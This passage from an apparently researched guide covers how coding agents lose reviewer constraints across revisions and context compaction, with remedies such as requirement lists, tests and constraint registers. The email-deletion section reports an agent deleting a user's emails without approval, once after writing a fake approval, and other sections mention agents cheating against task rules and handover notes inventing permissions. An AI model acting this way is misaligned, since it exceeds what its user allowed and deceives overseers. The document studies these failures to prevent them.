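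*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in older models. It examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of these, an intermediate edit had resembled the reference fix before the agent overwrote or corrupted it. Five intermediate versions were identical to the reference. Such losses were no more common in long runs than in short ones, so a crowded context window is a poor explanation for them.

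The paper gives a much larger headline figure, attributing 39.7% of the 914 failures to agents that reach correct code and then lose it. In most of those runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of the edits, which doesn't show that any edit was correct. The researchers resubmitted and confirmed only the five identical versions.

### How well agents maintain their own code

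*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested 13 coding agents on 26 tasks with a total of 227 revisions, which the paper calls rounds. Each task has between 5 and 15 revisions, and the agent works on one copy of the code in one session throughout. The revisions include extensions, which add something new; corrections, which adjust earlier behaviour; and conflicts, which overturn an earlier assumption. Every task has at least one correction and one conflict.

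In one task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing CSV files. The fifth revision moves the tool's checksums from separate files into a manifest and changes the algorithm that produces them. The tenth replaces the manifest field `blake2b` with two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`. The fifteenth changes how the tool hashes the rows of a snapshot. Each request seems to affect only a small part of the tool, but the agent can fail the last one by breaking something from the third revision.

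After each revision, the tests check the new requirements and every older one that is still in force. When a revision replaces a requirement, the researchers also replace its test. The tests run the program and check its behavior, not its source code, so they would not detect a violation of a review comment such as "Add no new dependency".

The benchmark has two main scores. For MT@4, the agent builds on its own earlier code and gets four attempts at each task. An attempt ends at the first revision that fails the tests, and every later revision counts as failed:

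$$\text{MT@4} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{revisions passed in at least one of four attempts}}{\text{revisions in the task}}$$

For SR, short for single-round, the agent gets one attempt at each revision and starts from a reference solution to all the earlier ones:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{revisions solved from the reference code}}{\text{all revisions}}$$

Suppose a task has five revisions, and an agent makes four attempts that first fail at revisions 2, 4, 3 and 2. The best attempt passed three of the five revisions, so the task scores 60% on MT@4. If the agent solves four of the five revisions when it starts each one from the reference code, its SR for the task is 80%.

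The table shows the six agents with the highest MT@4. A task counts as completed if at least one attempt passed every revision.

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9 | 59.0 | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 56.4 | 19.2% |

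The other seven had MT@4 scores between 1.9 and 29.4. For 12 of the 13 agents, SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4, even though SR allows only one attempt. Opus 4.6 had the highest SR but came third on MT@4, so the agent that is best at single requests isn't necessarily the best at maintaining its own work.

MT@4 also falls steeply over a task, from 46.7% at the first revision to 21.3% at the fifth, while SR stays between 52% and 57% from the third to the eighth. Much of this fall, which Shen and colleagues describe as rapid degradation, follows from the scoring rule, which counts an agent that fails one revision as failing all later ones. Of the cases that passed the first revision, about 78% also passed the second, and of those that passed the fourth, about 93% passed the fifth. The fall in MT@4 therefore doesn't show that later revisions are riskier. They aren't necessarily safer either,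 because the cases that reach them probably involve stronger agents and easier tasks.

### Was the agent's earlier code to blame?

The same model could solve 57.0% of the revisions that counted as failed in the multi-revision test when it started from the reference code. The share was 73.5% for corrections, 67.1% for conflicts and 59.4% for extensions. This does not necessarily mean that agents' own earlier code caused more than half of their failures.

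That claim is too strong for three reasons. First, the total appears to include revisions that the agent never reached because the attempt had already ended. It counts 886 failures at the first revision and 2,931 at the seventh, although fewer tasks have a seventh. Second, some of the effect is luck, since 15.0% of the failures at the first revision were solvable under SR even though both tests start from the same code there. Third, an agent that starts from the reference code also hasn't been through a long conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the conversation history. Still, the figure shows that the agent could complete many of the later revisions from a sound starting point.

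The researchers also had a language model label the cause of each failure in revisions that the agents did attempt, and checked the labels themselves. Dashes mark figures that the paper doesn't give:

| Main cause of failure | Extensions | Corrections | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a requirement | 90.1% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Regression | 2.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Stale behaviour | – | – | 14.9% |
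| Problem with tools or setup | 6.5% | – | 6.4% |

Requirements that the agent never met, whether from the current request or an earlier one, made up 87–90% of failures among strong, middling and weak agents alike. Undoing something that worked is much less common, though it becomes a bigger problem when a revision corrects earlier behaviour.

The regression figures may be somewhat low, because the label for missed requirements also covers behaviour "still required" from an earlier revision. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher shares, with regression at 18.2% for the strongest agents in later revisions and stale behaviour at 28.6% for the middle group. These must be shares of smaller subsets of failures, because missed requirements account for at least 87% of all failures in those groups.

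### Results for newer benchmarks

The models in that study are no longer the latest, and the best models' results on newer benchmarks are more encouraging. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models in October on 61 tasks from 34 projects. The agents received feedback that added or clarified requirements and feedback that reported failures to meet requirements already stated. The strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks. This score isn't directly comparable with the EvoCode-Bench scores, because the tasks differ and agents here could learn that they had failed and try again.

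Across all the models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions. The failures included incomplete repairs and regressions.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a change in the middle of a task by running each agent twice from the same saved code and conversation. In only one of the runs, the agent received an update that affected the task, such as a new requirement or a changed dependency. To succeed, the agent had to finish the current task and preserve the earlier work that was still valid. All 17 systems succeeded less often when they received an update.

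### Requirements spread over several messages

Review feedback reaches the agent a piece at a time, and this alone can make a model's answers worse. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing a Python function, into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the first message asks for a function that checks whether an account ever falls below zero. Later messages add that the input is a list of transactions, that the balance starts at zero, and what the function should return.

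Scores for 15 models were an average of 39% lower when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best answers were only slightly worse in the longer conversations, but their results varied much more from one run to the next.

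Laban and colleagues give several causes. The models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between, where most review comments end up.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models misread what the user intends, not that they lack the ability. Both accounts support stating the current requirements explicitly.

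The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for coding agents, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and answered in a chat without editing files or running tests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) comes closer to coding work, with 50 real software issues and newer models. Its simulated user reveals details late, changes some of them and switches between related tasks. By the end of each conversation, the requirements match those of the original issue, so the original tests still apply.

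GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the issues when it had the full instruction and 80% in the changing conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT-5.2 fell much further, from 80% to 62%. Three other models fell to zero, which the researchers link to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per message. There were only 50 issues, so a two-point difference is a single issue, but the drop for the better models is clearly far below 39%.

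### What researchers have tested, and what is inferred

Nobody appears to have run the most useful experiment, in which agents carry a set of accepted review comments through several revisions with and without each remedy. The evidence for the following five comes from related questions:

| Remedy | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a written list of requirements | Repeating earlier instructions improves answers in chat | A list in the project helps in the same way with code |
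| Write a test for each comment | Models can turn many review comments into working tests | The tests keep the comments in force later |
| Rerun all earlier tests | Five lost fixes passed when resubmitted | Agents can usually repair what the tests catch |
| Keep revisions small | Nothing directly | Smaller changes undo less, or make the damage easier to find |
| Restart from a clean state | Agents do better from reference code, and models do better with all instructions in one message | Restarting from a team's own last accepted version also helps |

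### Keep a list of requirements in force

The list is a short file that the agent reads before each revision. It should contain everything that currently applies to the piece of work, including accepted review comments. For the export, it might look like this:

| No. | Requirement | Applies to | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format dates with `format_date` | Every date, including the one in the file name | Reviewer |
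| 2 | Add no package to `requirements.txt` | The whole export | Test |
| 3 | Return errors as JSON with a code and a message | Every error, including a bad date range | Test |
| 4 | Export any number of orders (no row limit) | The export and any code that checks its size | Test |

Whoever fills in the "Applies to" column has to decide how widely a comment applies. In this example, the reviewer's comment about dates in the table also applies to the file name.

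When feedback changes a requirement, the new entry should replace the old one. If the list only collects comments, the agent has to work out which ones still apply. An outdated entry could do real harm, since Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow outdated instructions. If two entries conflict, the agent should stop and ask, and the answer should go into the list. Rules that apply to the whole project belong in the instruction file instead.

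The best support comes from Laban and colleagues, who had the user repeat all earlier requirements in every message. Results improved by 15–20% but stayed below those for a complete instruction. Warning the model that requirements would arrive gradually improved results by only about 1%. Repeating the requirements themselves therefore seems to matter.

In EvoCode-Bench, agents averaged 50.1 on the four tasks that keep lasting requirements in a project document, compared with about 21 on the rest. This is a weaker hint, because four tasks are too few to rule out that they were just easier.

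### Turn each comment into a test

A list still depends on the agent reading and following it, whereas a test can show that a requirement has been broken. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, developed a procedure for turning review comments into tests. Their aim was to score automated reviewers, so they did not study whether the tests protect feedback in later revisions, but the procedure carries over well:

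1. Keep only comments that identify a specific problem that somebody can check objectively. Questions, praise and general remarks drop out.
2. Set up an environment in which the project's code runs reliably.
3. Give a model the comment together with the code from before and after the fix, and ask it for a test.
4. Run the test on both versions. Accept it only if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Otherwise, return the error messages to the model and let it try again, up to three attempts in all.
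5. Give a coding agent the comment but not the test, and check that its fix passes.

One of the comments concerned a Python library for building Telegram bots. A keyboard in this library is a list of rows of buttons, and a new function was supposed to reject badly formed ones. The reviewer noticed that the function looked inside the first row before checking that it was a row, so the input `[1]` would cause a crash. The test based on this comment calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return `False`. The original code fails this test, and the corrected code passes.

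The researchers started with 1,313 comments. The first step left 595, and they obtained working tests for 481 of those. In the last step, an agent had to satisfy each test from the comment alone, which left 234. Some of the losses in that step must be the agent's fault, but others may come from tests that accept only one particular solution. Of the final tests, 82% inspect the source code and only 18% run it. For instance, one requires the name `TextField` to appear in the code because the reviewer had asked for that type of database field. Such a test will reject a different solution even if it is just as good, so a person should read each test before a team relies on it.

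In the export example, the comment about dependencies could become this test:

```python
APPROVED = {"flask", "sqlalchemy"}

def test_no_unapproved_package():
    with open("requirements.txt") as file:
        names = {line.split("==")[0].strip() for line in file if line.strip()}
    assert names <= APPROVED
```

It fails on the first revision, which added the outside library, and passes on the second. It fails again on the third, which added the library back.

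The comment about errors is harder to enforce with a test. The export had no date range when the reviewer wrote the comment, so a test written then would check only the errors that already existed. Those still return JSON in the third revision, so the test would pass even though the new error is in plain English. A test based on a comment covers the code the comment was about, but new code often needs its own test. An agent that goes through the list before each revision may notice this.

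### Rerun every earlier test

After each revision, the agent or the harness should run all the tests, including those written for earlier review comments. Running only the tests for the latest request would miss most regressions. When a requirement changes, somebody has to update its test in the same revision, or the outdated test will fail and push the agent back towards the old behaviour.

Saving a version each time everything passes is also worthwhile. Agents in Kim and colleagues' study produced five fixes that matched the reference, then destroyed them in later revisions. When the researchers resubmitted those fixes, all five passed. This shows that a saved version can rescue a run, but the researchers already knew which version to pick. A team has to choose using its own tests, which may miss errors.

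A failing test also doesn't guarantee a repair: few failed stages recovered in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. Asking the agent to review its work again doesn't replace tests either. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a second pass over an agent's fixes for 500 software issues, guided by written checking procedures. It turned eight failing fixes into passing ones and two passing ones into failing ones. It also changed 86 of the 405 fixes that passed both before and after. A second pass can help, but it also changes many fixes that already work, so the tests should run again afterwards.

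### Keep revisions small

Splitting a large revision into smaller ones may not make it less likely that earlier feedback is undone, because each revision touches less accepted code but there are more of them. If one large revision has a 5% chance of undoing a fix made for a review comment and each half has a 2.5% chance, the total risk is almost the same. The clearer benefit is that when a test fails after a small change, there is less code to search and less to throw away.

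It makes sense to give the agent all the known requirements at the start and have it work through them in small steps. Laban and colleagues saw performance drop even when they spread an instruction over just two messages. For the export, the agent could handle the date range in one revision and the support for large files in another, running the full set of tests after each.

A change that overturns an earlier requirement should probably get its own revision. In the first three revisions of EvoCode-Bench tasks, agents passed 43.2% of extensions but only 31.9% of corrections and 25.0% of conflicts. It also seems sensible to tell the agent to edit existing files in place and explain any need to regenerate one. Both suggestions are untested.

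### Restart from a clean state

If repairs keep failing, a fresh start may be better than another correction. A restart involves four steps:

1. Update the list of requirements, including anything learned from the failed attempt.
2. Return the code to the last version that the reviewer accepted and that passed every test.
3. Open a new session and give the agent the list and the current request in one message. Leave out the old plan and the abandoned code.
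4. Run all the tests on the result.

Laban and colleagues recommend a similar approach for chat, in which the user asks the model to combine all the requirements into one instruction and then uses it in a new conversation. Their test with all the pieces in one message supports this. For code, the gap between SR and MT@4 suggests that a clean starting point helps, but Shen and colleagues note that they did not test restarts. Their agents started from a reference solution known to pass, while a team's last accepted version may contain undiscovered faults.

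A single error isn't a good reason to start over. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. It also found that prolonged repair rarely helps, and recommends limiting it. Two failed corrections seem a reasonable limit, given the 15.4% recovery rate that Feng and colleagues found, though nobody has compared different cut-offs.

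A restart also discards everything that exists only in the conversation, so the first step is essential. In the export example, the third revision was effectively a restart without a list, and the agent brought back the library the reviewer had rejected the day before.

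## Preserving instructions when the conversation is compressed

A developer decides when to restart a session, but compaction usually starts automatically, often in the middle of a task. It removes most of the conversation, so a review comment stays in the model's input only if it is in the shortened version or in a file the agent reads again.

In the CSV export example, suppose the agent had made all three revisions in one session and the harness had compacted the history after the second. A typical summary might record that the export works and uses Python's built-in CSV module, and that the next tasks are the date range and large exports. This is accurate and useful, but it leaves out the instruction not to use an outside library.

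### How compaction works

Most coding agents compact the history in four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when they pass a threshold.
2. It sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. It replaces the old messages with the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages word for word.
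4. It puts back standard text such as the system prompt, and the agent continues.

Compression usually starts when the conversation reaches 90–95% of the context window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reduced conversations of about 100,000 tokens to summaries of between 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of much shorter conversations were nearly the same length.

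Summary prompts differ in whether they mention instructions. A default prompt from Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps. The prompt in Pi, an open-source harness, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

Products also differ in what they restore after compaction. Claude Code reloads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md. According to *context window*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't reload rules that apply only to certain folders or files. Those rules entered the conversation when the agent opened a matching file, so compaction summarises them with everything else. Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified, but for a file of over 5,000 tokens it restores only the path. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can restore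 sections of AGENTS.md after compaction, but this is off by default.

It can be hard to find out which instructions survived compression. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service for developers that returns the shortened history in encrypted form, so nobody can read it to check for a missing comment. Accounts of Codex itself differ. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that replaces the conversation. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of personal notes by lin-guanguo, describes a second route, for models from other providers, that keeps all the user's messages alongside the summary. On that route, a review comment the user typed would survive word for word, but one the agent fetched from GitHub with a tool might not.

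A long session can go through many compactions, and each starts from the previous summary. An instruction missing from one summary can't reappear in the next unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it again. The harness could summarise the full history each time, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

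### Four ways to shorten a history

Summarising is the most common method, but there are others, and many harnesses combine them:

| Method | What the model still receives | How an instruction can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Whatever the summarising model considered useful | The summary omits it or changes its meaning |
| Pruning tool outputs | The messages, plus recent tool outputs | It was in an old output, such as a review that the agent fetched |
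| Mechanical shortening | Parts that a fixed rule selects, such as all user messages | It was in a part that the rule removes |
| Saving the history to disk | A summary and the location of the full history | The agent never opens the saved file |

Salle and colleagues compared several of these methods in OpenCode on three benchmarks of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. No method clearly beat plain summarising. On the research paper benchmark, pruning old tool outputs gave similar scores. Saving the history to disk also made little difference on that benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 out of 1.

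Using a cheaper model for the summary is risky. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. These comparisons rest on two runs for each of three papers, so small differences mean little.

Mechanical shortening methods differ widely in what they keep. One extension for Pi, transparent-compact-pi, keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text, but removes tool outputs and reasoning (the working text that a model writes before it answers). Another, pi-vcc, keeps a shortened version of the first request and a recent stretch of the session. Transparent-compact-pi would keep a review comment from the middle of a session, but pi-vcc might drop it.

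Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of question, a summary can hold the information needed to answer in less space than any selection of the original items. A real summariser may not achieve this. The researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the only questions would be whether a given item was in the set. Answers based on its summary were close to random guessing. Few projects have 15,000 rules, but the test shows that telling a summariser what to preserve doesn't guarantee that it will.

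### When the instruction is still there but has less effect

Avoiding compaction doesn't fully solve the problem, because models also use information less reliably as their input grows. This is long-context degradation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models followed an instruction given in the first message of a tool-using conversation of about 100,000 tokens. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which followed the instruction. Without compaction, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b chose that answer 65% of the time, compared with 46% when it had never received the instruction. When the researchers compacted the conversation and placed the instruction after the summary, the figure was about 98%. For two smaller models, an instruction at the start of the long conversation made almost no difference.

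The test probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers built the conversations by joining existing ones and adding the instruction afterwards, so the earlier replies don't follow it. Those replies may make a model less likely to follow the instruction. In a more natural session, described next, the same model followed an instruction up to the 100,000-token limit.

### An instruction not to delete emails

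Wang and colleagues modelled this experiment on a reported incident in which an agent began deleting its user's emails after compaction. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The emails exceeded the 100,000-token limit, so the harness compacted the history once. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

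| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary still contained the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing. This supports the idea that the missing instruction caused most of the deletions, but the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide. The researchers made only 20 separate runs up to the point of compaction, then continued each one five times with a different phrase, such as "Keep going" or "Continue", so the 25 sessions come from five summaries.

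### How often constraints survive

The same study tested 15 constraints on a larger scale. They included "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and "Reply in bullet points only". The researchers added each one to the first message of long conversations of three kinds, compacted them, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still there. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them. The table shows the share of constraints that survived with two of the models:

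| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The study's headline figure of 17% is an average over 24 combinations of method and conversation. Some of these used two smaller models, which never kept more than 12.5%, or two methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing. The average depends heavily on which methods the researchers chose, so it isn't a good forecast for any particular coding agent.

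Whether a constraint survives also depends on where and how the user states it. In the tool-use conversations, with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 36% of constraints survived when they were in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38% for constraints that didn't specify how long they applied. Repeating a constraint helped too, though most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions.

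Wang and colleagues also collected 126 real constraints from GitHub issues and records of coding agents working on those issues. One constraint was to ignore runtime errors about sending tracing information. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

A missing constraint often did no harm. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b what to do next, it chose the answer that followed the constraint 80–86% of the time after compaction, and 93–98% of the time when they added the constraint back. Even the method that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints scored 80%. Many of these constraints probably require what a sensible agent would do anyway. Losing a rule is more likely to do harm when the rule differs from common practice, such as a ban on a popular library.

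### Good task scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues show that an agent can lose its rules without a visible effect on its score. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Compaction was much less frequent at the highest threshold, where GPT-5.4, for example, averaged about 2 compactions per run instead of 15. Task scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have context windows of about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The results for training a small model were too variable to support a conclusion.

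The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first message contained these rules, and the summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Even so, on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

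Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference could explain part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. Claude compacted less often than the GPT models at the lowest threshold, so the later averages probably come mostly from the GPT models, which were already losing more rules. Few runs reached the thirtieth compaction.

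The experiment doesn't show that rules missing from the summaries led to cheating, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

The researchers then looked at 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, most likely a better guide to everyday work. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and were still in force. Of these, 81% survived in the next summary, or about 75% according to a second model acting as judge. The losses were very uneven:

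| Type of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what not to do or change) | 36.8% |

A summary is meant to let the agent continue its work. The agent needs to know what it is building to do that, but it can continue without knowing that it should leave a folder alone. The files also show the features but usually not the prohibitions. Wang and colleagues likewise found that constraints on process survived least often. In the export example, the ban on new dependencies is therefore more likely to be lost than the request for a date range.

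### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two figures differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted only instructions about how to do a task, while more than a third of the constraints in the SWE-chat sample are features to build, which are the easiest to keep. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because about 64% of the process instructions and scope exclusions in that sample were also kept.

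The summarising model probably explains more. Most of the models behind the 17% are small and open, whereas the SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code. The instructions also differed. Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into conversations that had developed without them, while Salle and colleagues extracted constraints that still applied to the user's current work. In addition, one judge required the summary to contain the instruction, in some wording, while the other also accepted a clear implication.

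The 28.6% ceiling for constraints from GitHub issues is harder to reconcile with the 81% figure, because both concern real coding work. The models and judges differed here too, but nobody has run the same constraints through both setups to measure how much each difference matters.

Someone using a current commercial agent should probably expect a survival rate closer to 81%. Even at that rate, a session with about six constraints, as in the SWE-chat sample, would keep all of them only 28% of the time if the losses were independent.

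### Losing a decision

Compaction can also remove a decision that the agent made for itself. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied one such case in *Wait...what was I doing?*. A user of Pi complained that text copied from the terminal contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function and decided to write one. The first compaction came before it had written any code for it. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution was impossible.

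The researchers saved the session as it was just before the compaction and continued it many times with different methods. They then counted how often the agent carried out its original decision:

| Method | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

None of the three methods kept the decision, because the agent had written it only in its reasoning, which all three remove. But transparent-compact-pi kept the agent's visible remarks in order, including one about checking how an extension could reach the relevant part of Pi. Most agents that followed the decision worked it out again from the code. Agents were more likely to succeed if they had the idea before re-reading the main file (65 of 76 runs) than if they didn't (38 of 86).

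Of Pi's 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that an extension could not intercept the copy function, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. The effect was more pronounced with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the decision in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of transparent-compact-pi that had no access to the earlier reasoning.

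Woolford and Suzuki registered their hypotheses in advance, and the models that scored the runs weren't told which method each had used. These are strengths, but the study covers one decision in one session, and Woolford designed the method that did best. They also chose the case because an agent using pi-vcc had failed there, which could make pi-vcc look unusually bad. A run that abandoned the decision might still have produced a reasonable workaround. Woolford found in an earlier study that the best-performing method's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with a stronger model.

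Some agents in the uncompacted runs also doubted that the plan would work, but they still had the reasons for it and soon settled the doubt. After compaction, an agent can easily arrive at the same doubt by reading the code, but it may no longer have the answer. A note of an important decision should therefore include the objection considered and why it didn't hold.

### Store constraints outside the conversation

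A register is a list of constraints that the harness keeps separately from the conversation, so that compaction can't shorten it. Wang and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives.
2. It asks whether any instruction in the message would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later.
3. If so, it adds the instruction to the register as one sentence, unless it is already there.
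4. When the harness compacts the conversation, it adds the whole register after the summary.

The register caught 90–95% of the constraints in the three kinds of conversation. Correct answers to the two-choice questions rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Processing a conversation of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

This is the best result for any remedy here, but the test was fairly easy. Each constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which is almost exactly what the small model is meant to detect. The researchers didn't test the register on the constraints from GitHub issues. It might miss many of those because its prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task. The register also only adds entries, so an instruction that the user has withdrawn would stay on the list.

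Asking for constraints in the summary prompt is simpler but much less reliable. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to Anthropic's prompt, the survival rate of constraints in the chat conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who build their own agents on Claude can write such a summary prompt.

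Most teams can get much of the benefit of a register from ordinary files. The top-level instruction file is enough for project-wide rules if the harness reloads it after compaction, but the agent has to reread the list of requirements for the current piece of work. In Claude Code, it may not be among the five files that come back, since it could easily be older than the code the agent has been editing. A line in CLAUDE.md can cover this:

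> Read `docs/export-requirements.md` before each revision and again after the conversation has been compacted.

An agent may not notice that compaction has happened, so telling it to read the file before each revision is more dependable than telling it to do so after compaction. The agent can also write to such a file as it works. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing tool Inspect, describes a memory tool that lets an agent save important context to files before compaction.

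### Restate them after compaction

Repeating the constraints in the next message needs no special tools. It restores instructions that are missing and reinforces those that have lost their effect over a long conversation. It may also help the constraints survive the next compaction, because later instructions are kept more often than earlier ones.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In the two-choice tests, models followed a constraint placed right before the question more than 90% of the time. But restating the instruction about emails only reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The two-choice tests cover a single reply, while the email agent had to keep following the instruction through many steps. Its summary could also describe its task as deleting emails. In one failure, the agent wrote what looked like the user's approval and then deleted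 an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

Restating a rule therefore seems good enough when a reviewer can correct a mistake, as with date formats. For an action that can't be undone, the harness should block the tool call until the user approves it, which the email agent's harness didn't do.

### Compact earlier or less often

Anthropic's documentation suggests running `/compact` with instructions about what to keep before starting a long new task. This gives the user some control over the summary, and it also means that the conversation is shorter when the harness compacts it. A command in this form might look like this:

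> /compact Keep the reviewer's three comments word for word, and the reason for using the built-in CSV module.

Constraints are more likely to survive compaction when the conversation is shorter. When Wang and colleagues compacted the tool-use conversations at 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, constraints from the first message survived 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000.

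However, a lower threshold leads to more compactions. If a constraint had an independent 59% chance of surviving each of two compactions at 50,000 tokens, it would survive both 35% of the time, which is no better than one compaction at 100,000. The second might do less damage because the constraint would already be in a short summary, but Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions. Salle and colleagues found more rules missing after repeated compaction, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers with a low threshold. Lowering the automatic threshold for its own sake is therefore hard to recommend. Compacting once at a natural break, with a list of what to keep, makes more sense.

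Another option is to compact less often. Several current models accept a million tokens, and an agent can give large reading jobs to a subagent so that the files stay out of the main conversation. Compacting less often doesn't solve long-context degradation, and it costs more. In Woolford and Suzuki's case, the median run without compaction processed about 34 million input tokens, compared with 15 to 21 million for the three compaction methods.

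### Start a fresh session with a written handover

A handover is a short note that replaces the entire old conversation. Nobody appears to have compared handovers with automatic compaction on the same coding tasks, so the case for them is indirect. Automatic compaction selects what to keep before the developer makes the next request, whereas a developer who writes a handover usually knows what that request will be. The developer can also correct the note before the agent sees it.

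That check is important if the agent writes the first draft. Woolford and Suzuki cite a study that found agents' own handover notes sometimes contain permissions and restrictions with no basis in the history. False approvals in such notes led agents to take unauthorised actions.

For the export, a handover after the second revision could look like this:

> **In force:** Format every date with `format_date`. Add no package to `requirements.txt`. Return every error as JSON with a code and a message.
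>
> **Decided:** Write the file with Python's built-in `csv` module. It can write one row at a time, so large exports don't need an outside library.
>
> **Next:** Let users pick a date range and include it in the file name. Then make the export work for a very large number of orders.

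## Checking and enforcing conventions before code is accepted

How much checking a team needs depends on how often agents break the rules they receive.

### How often agents follow written rules

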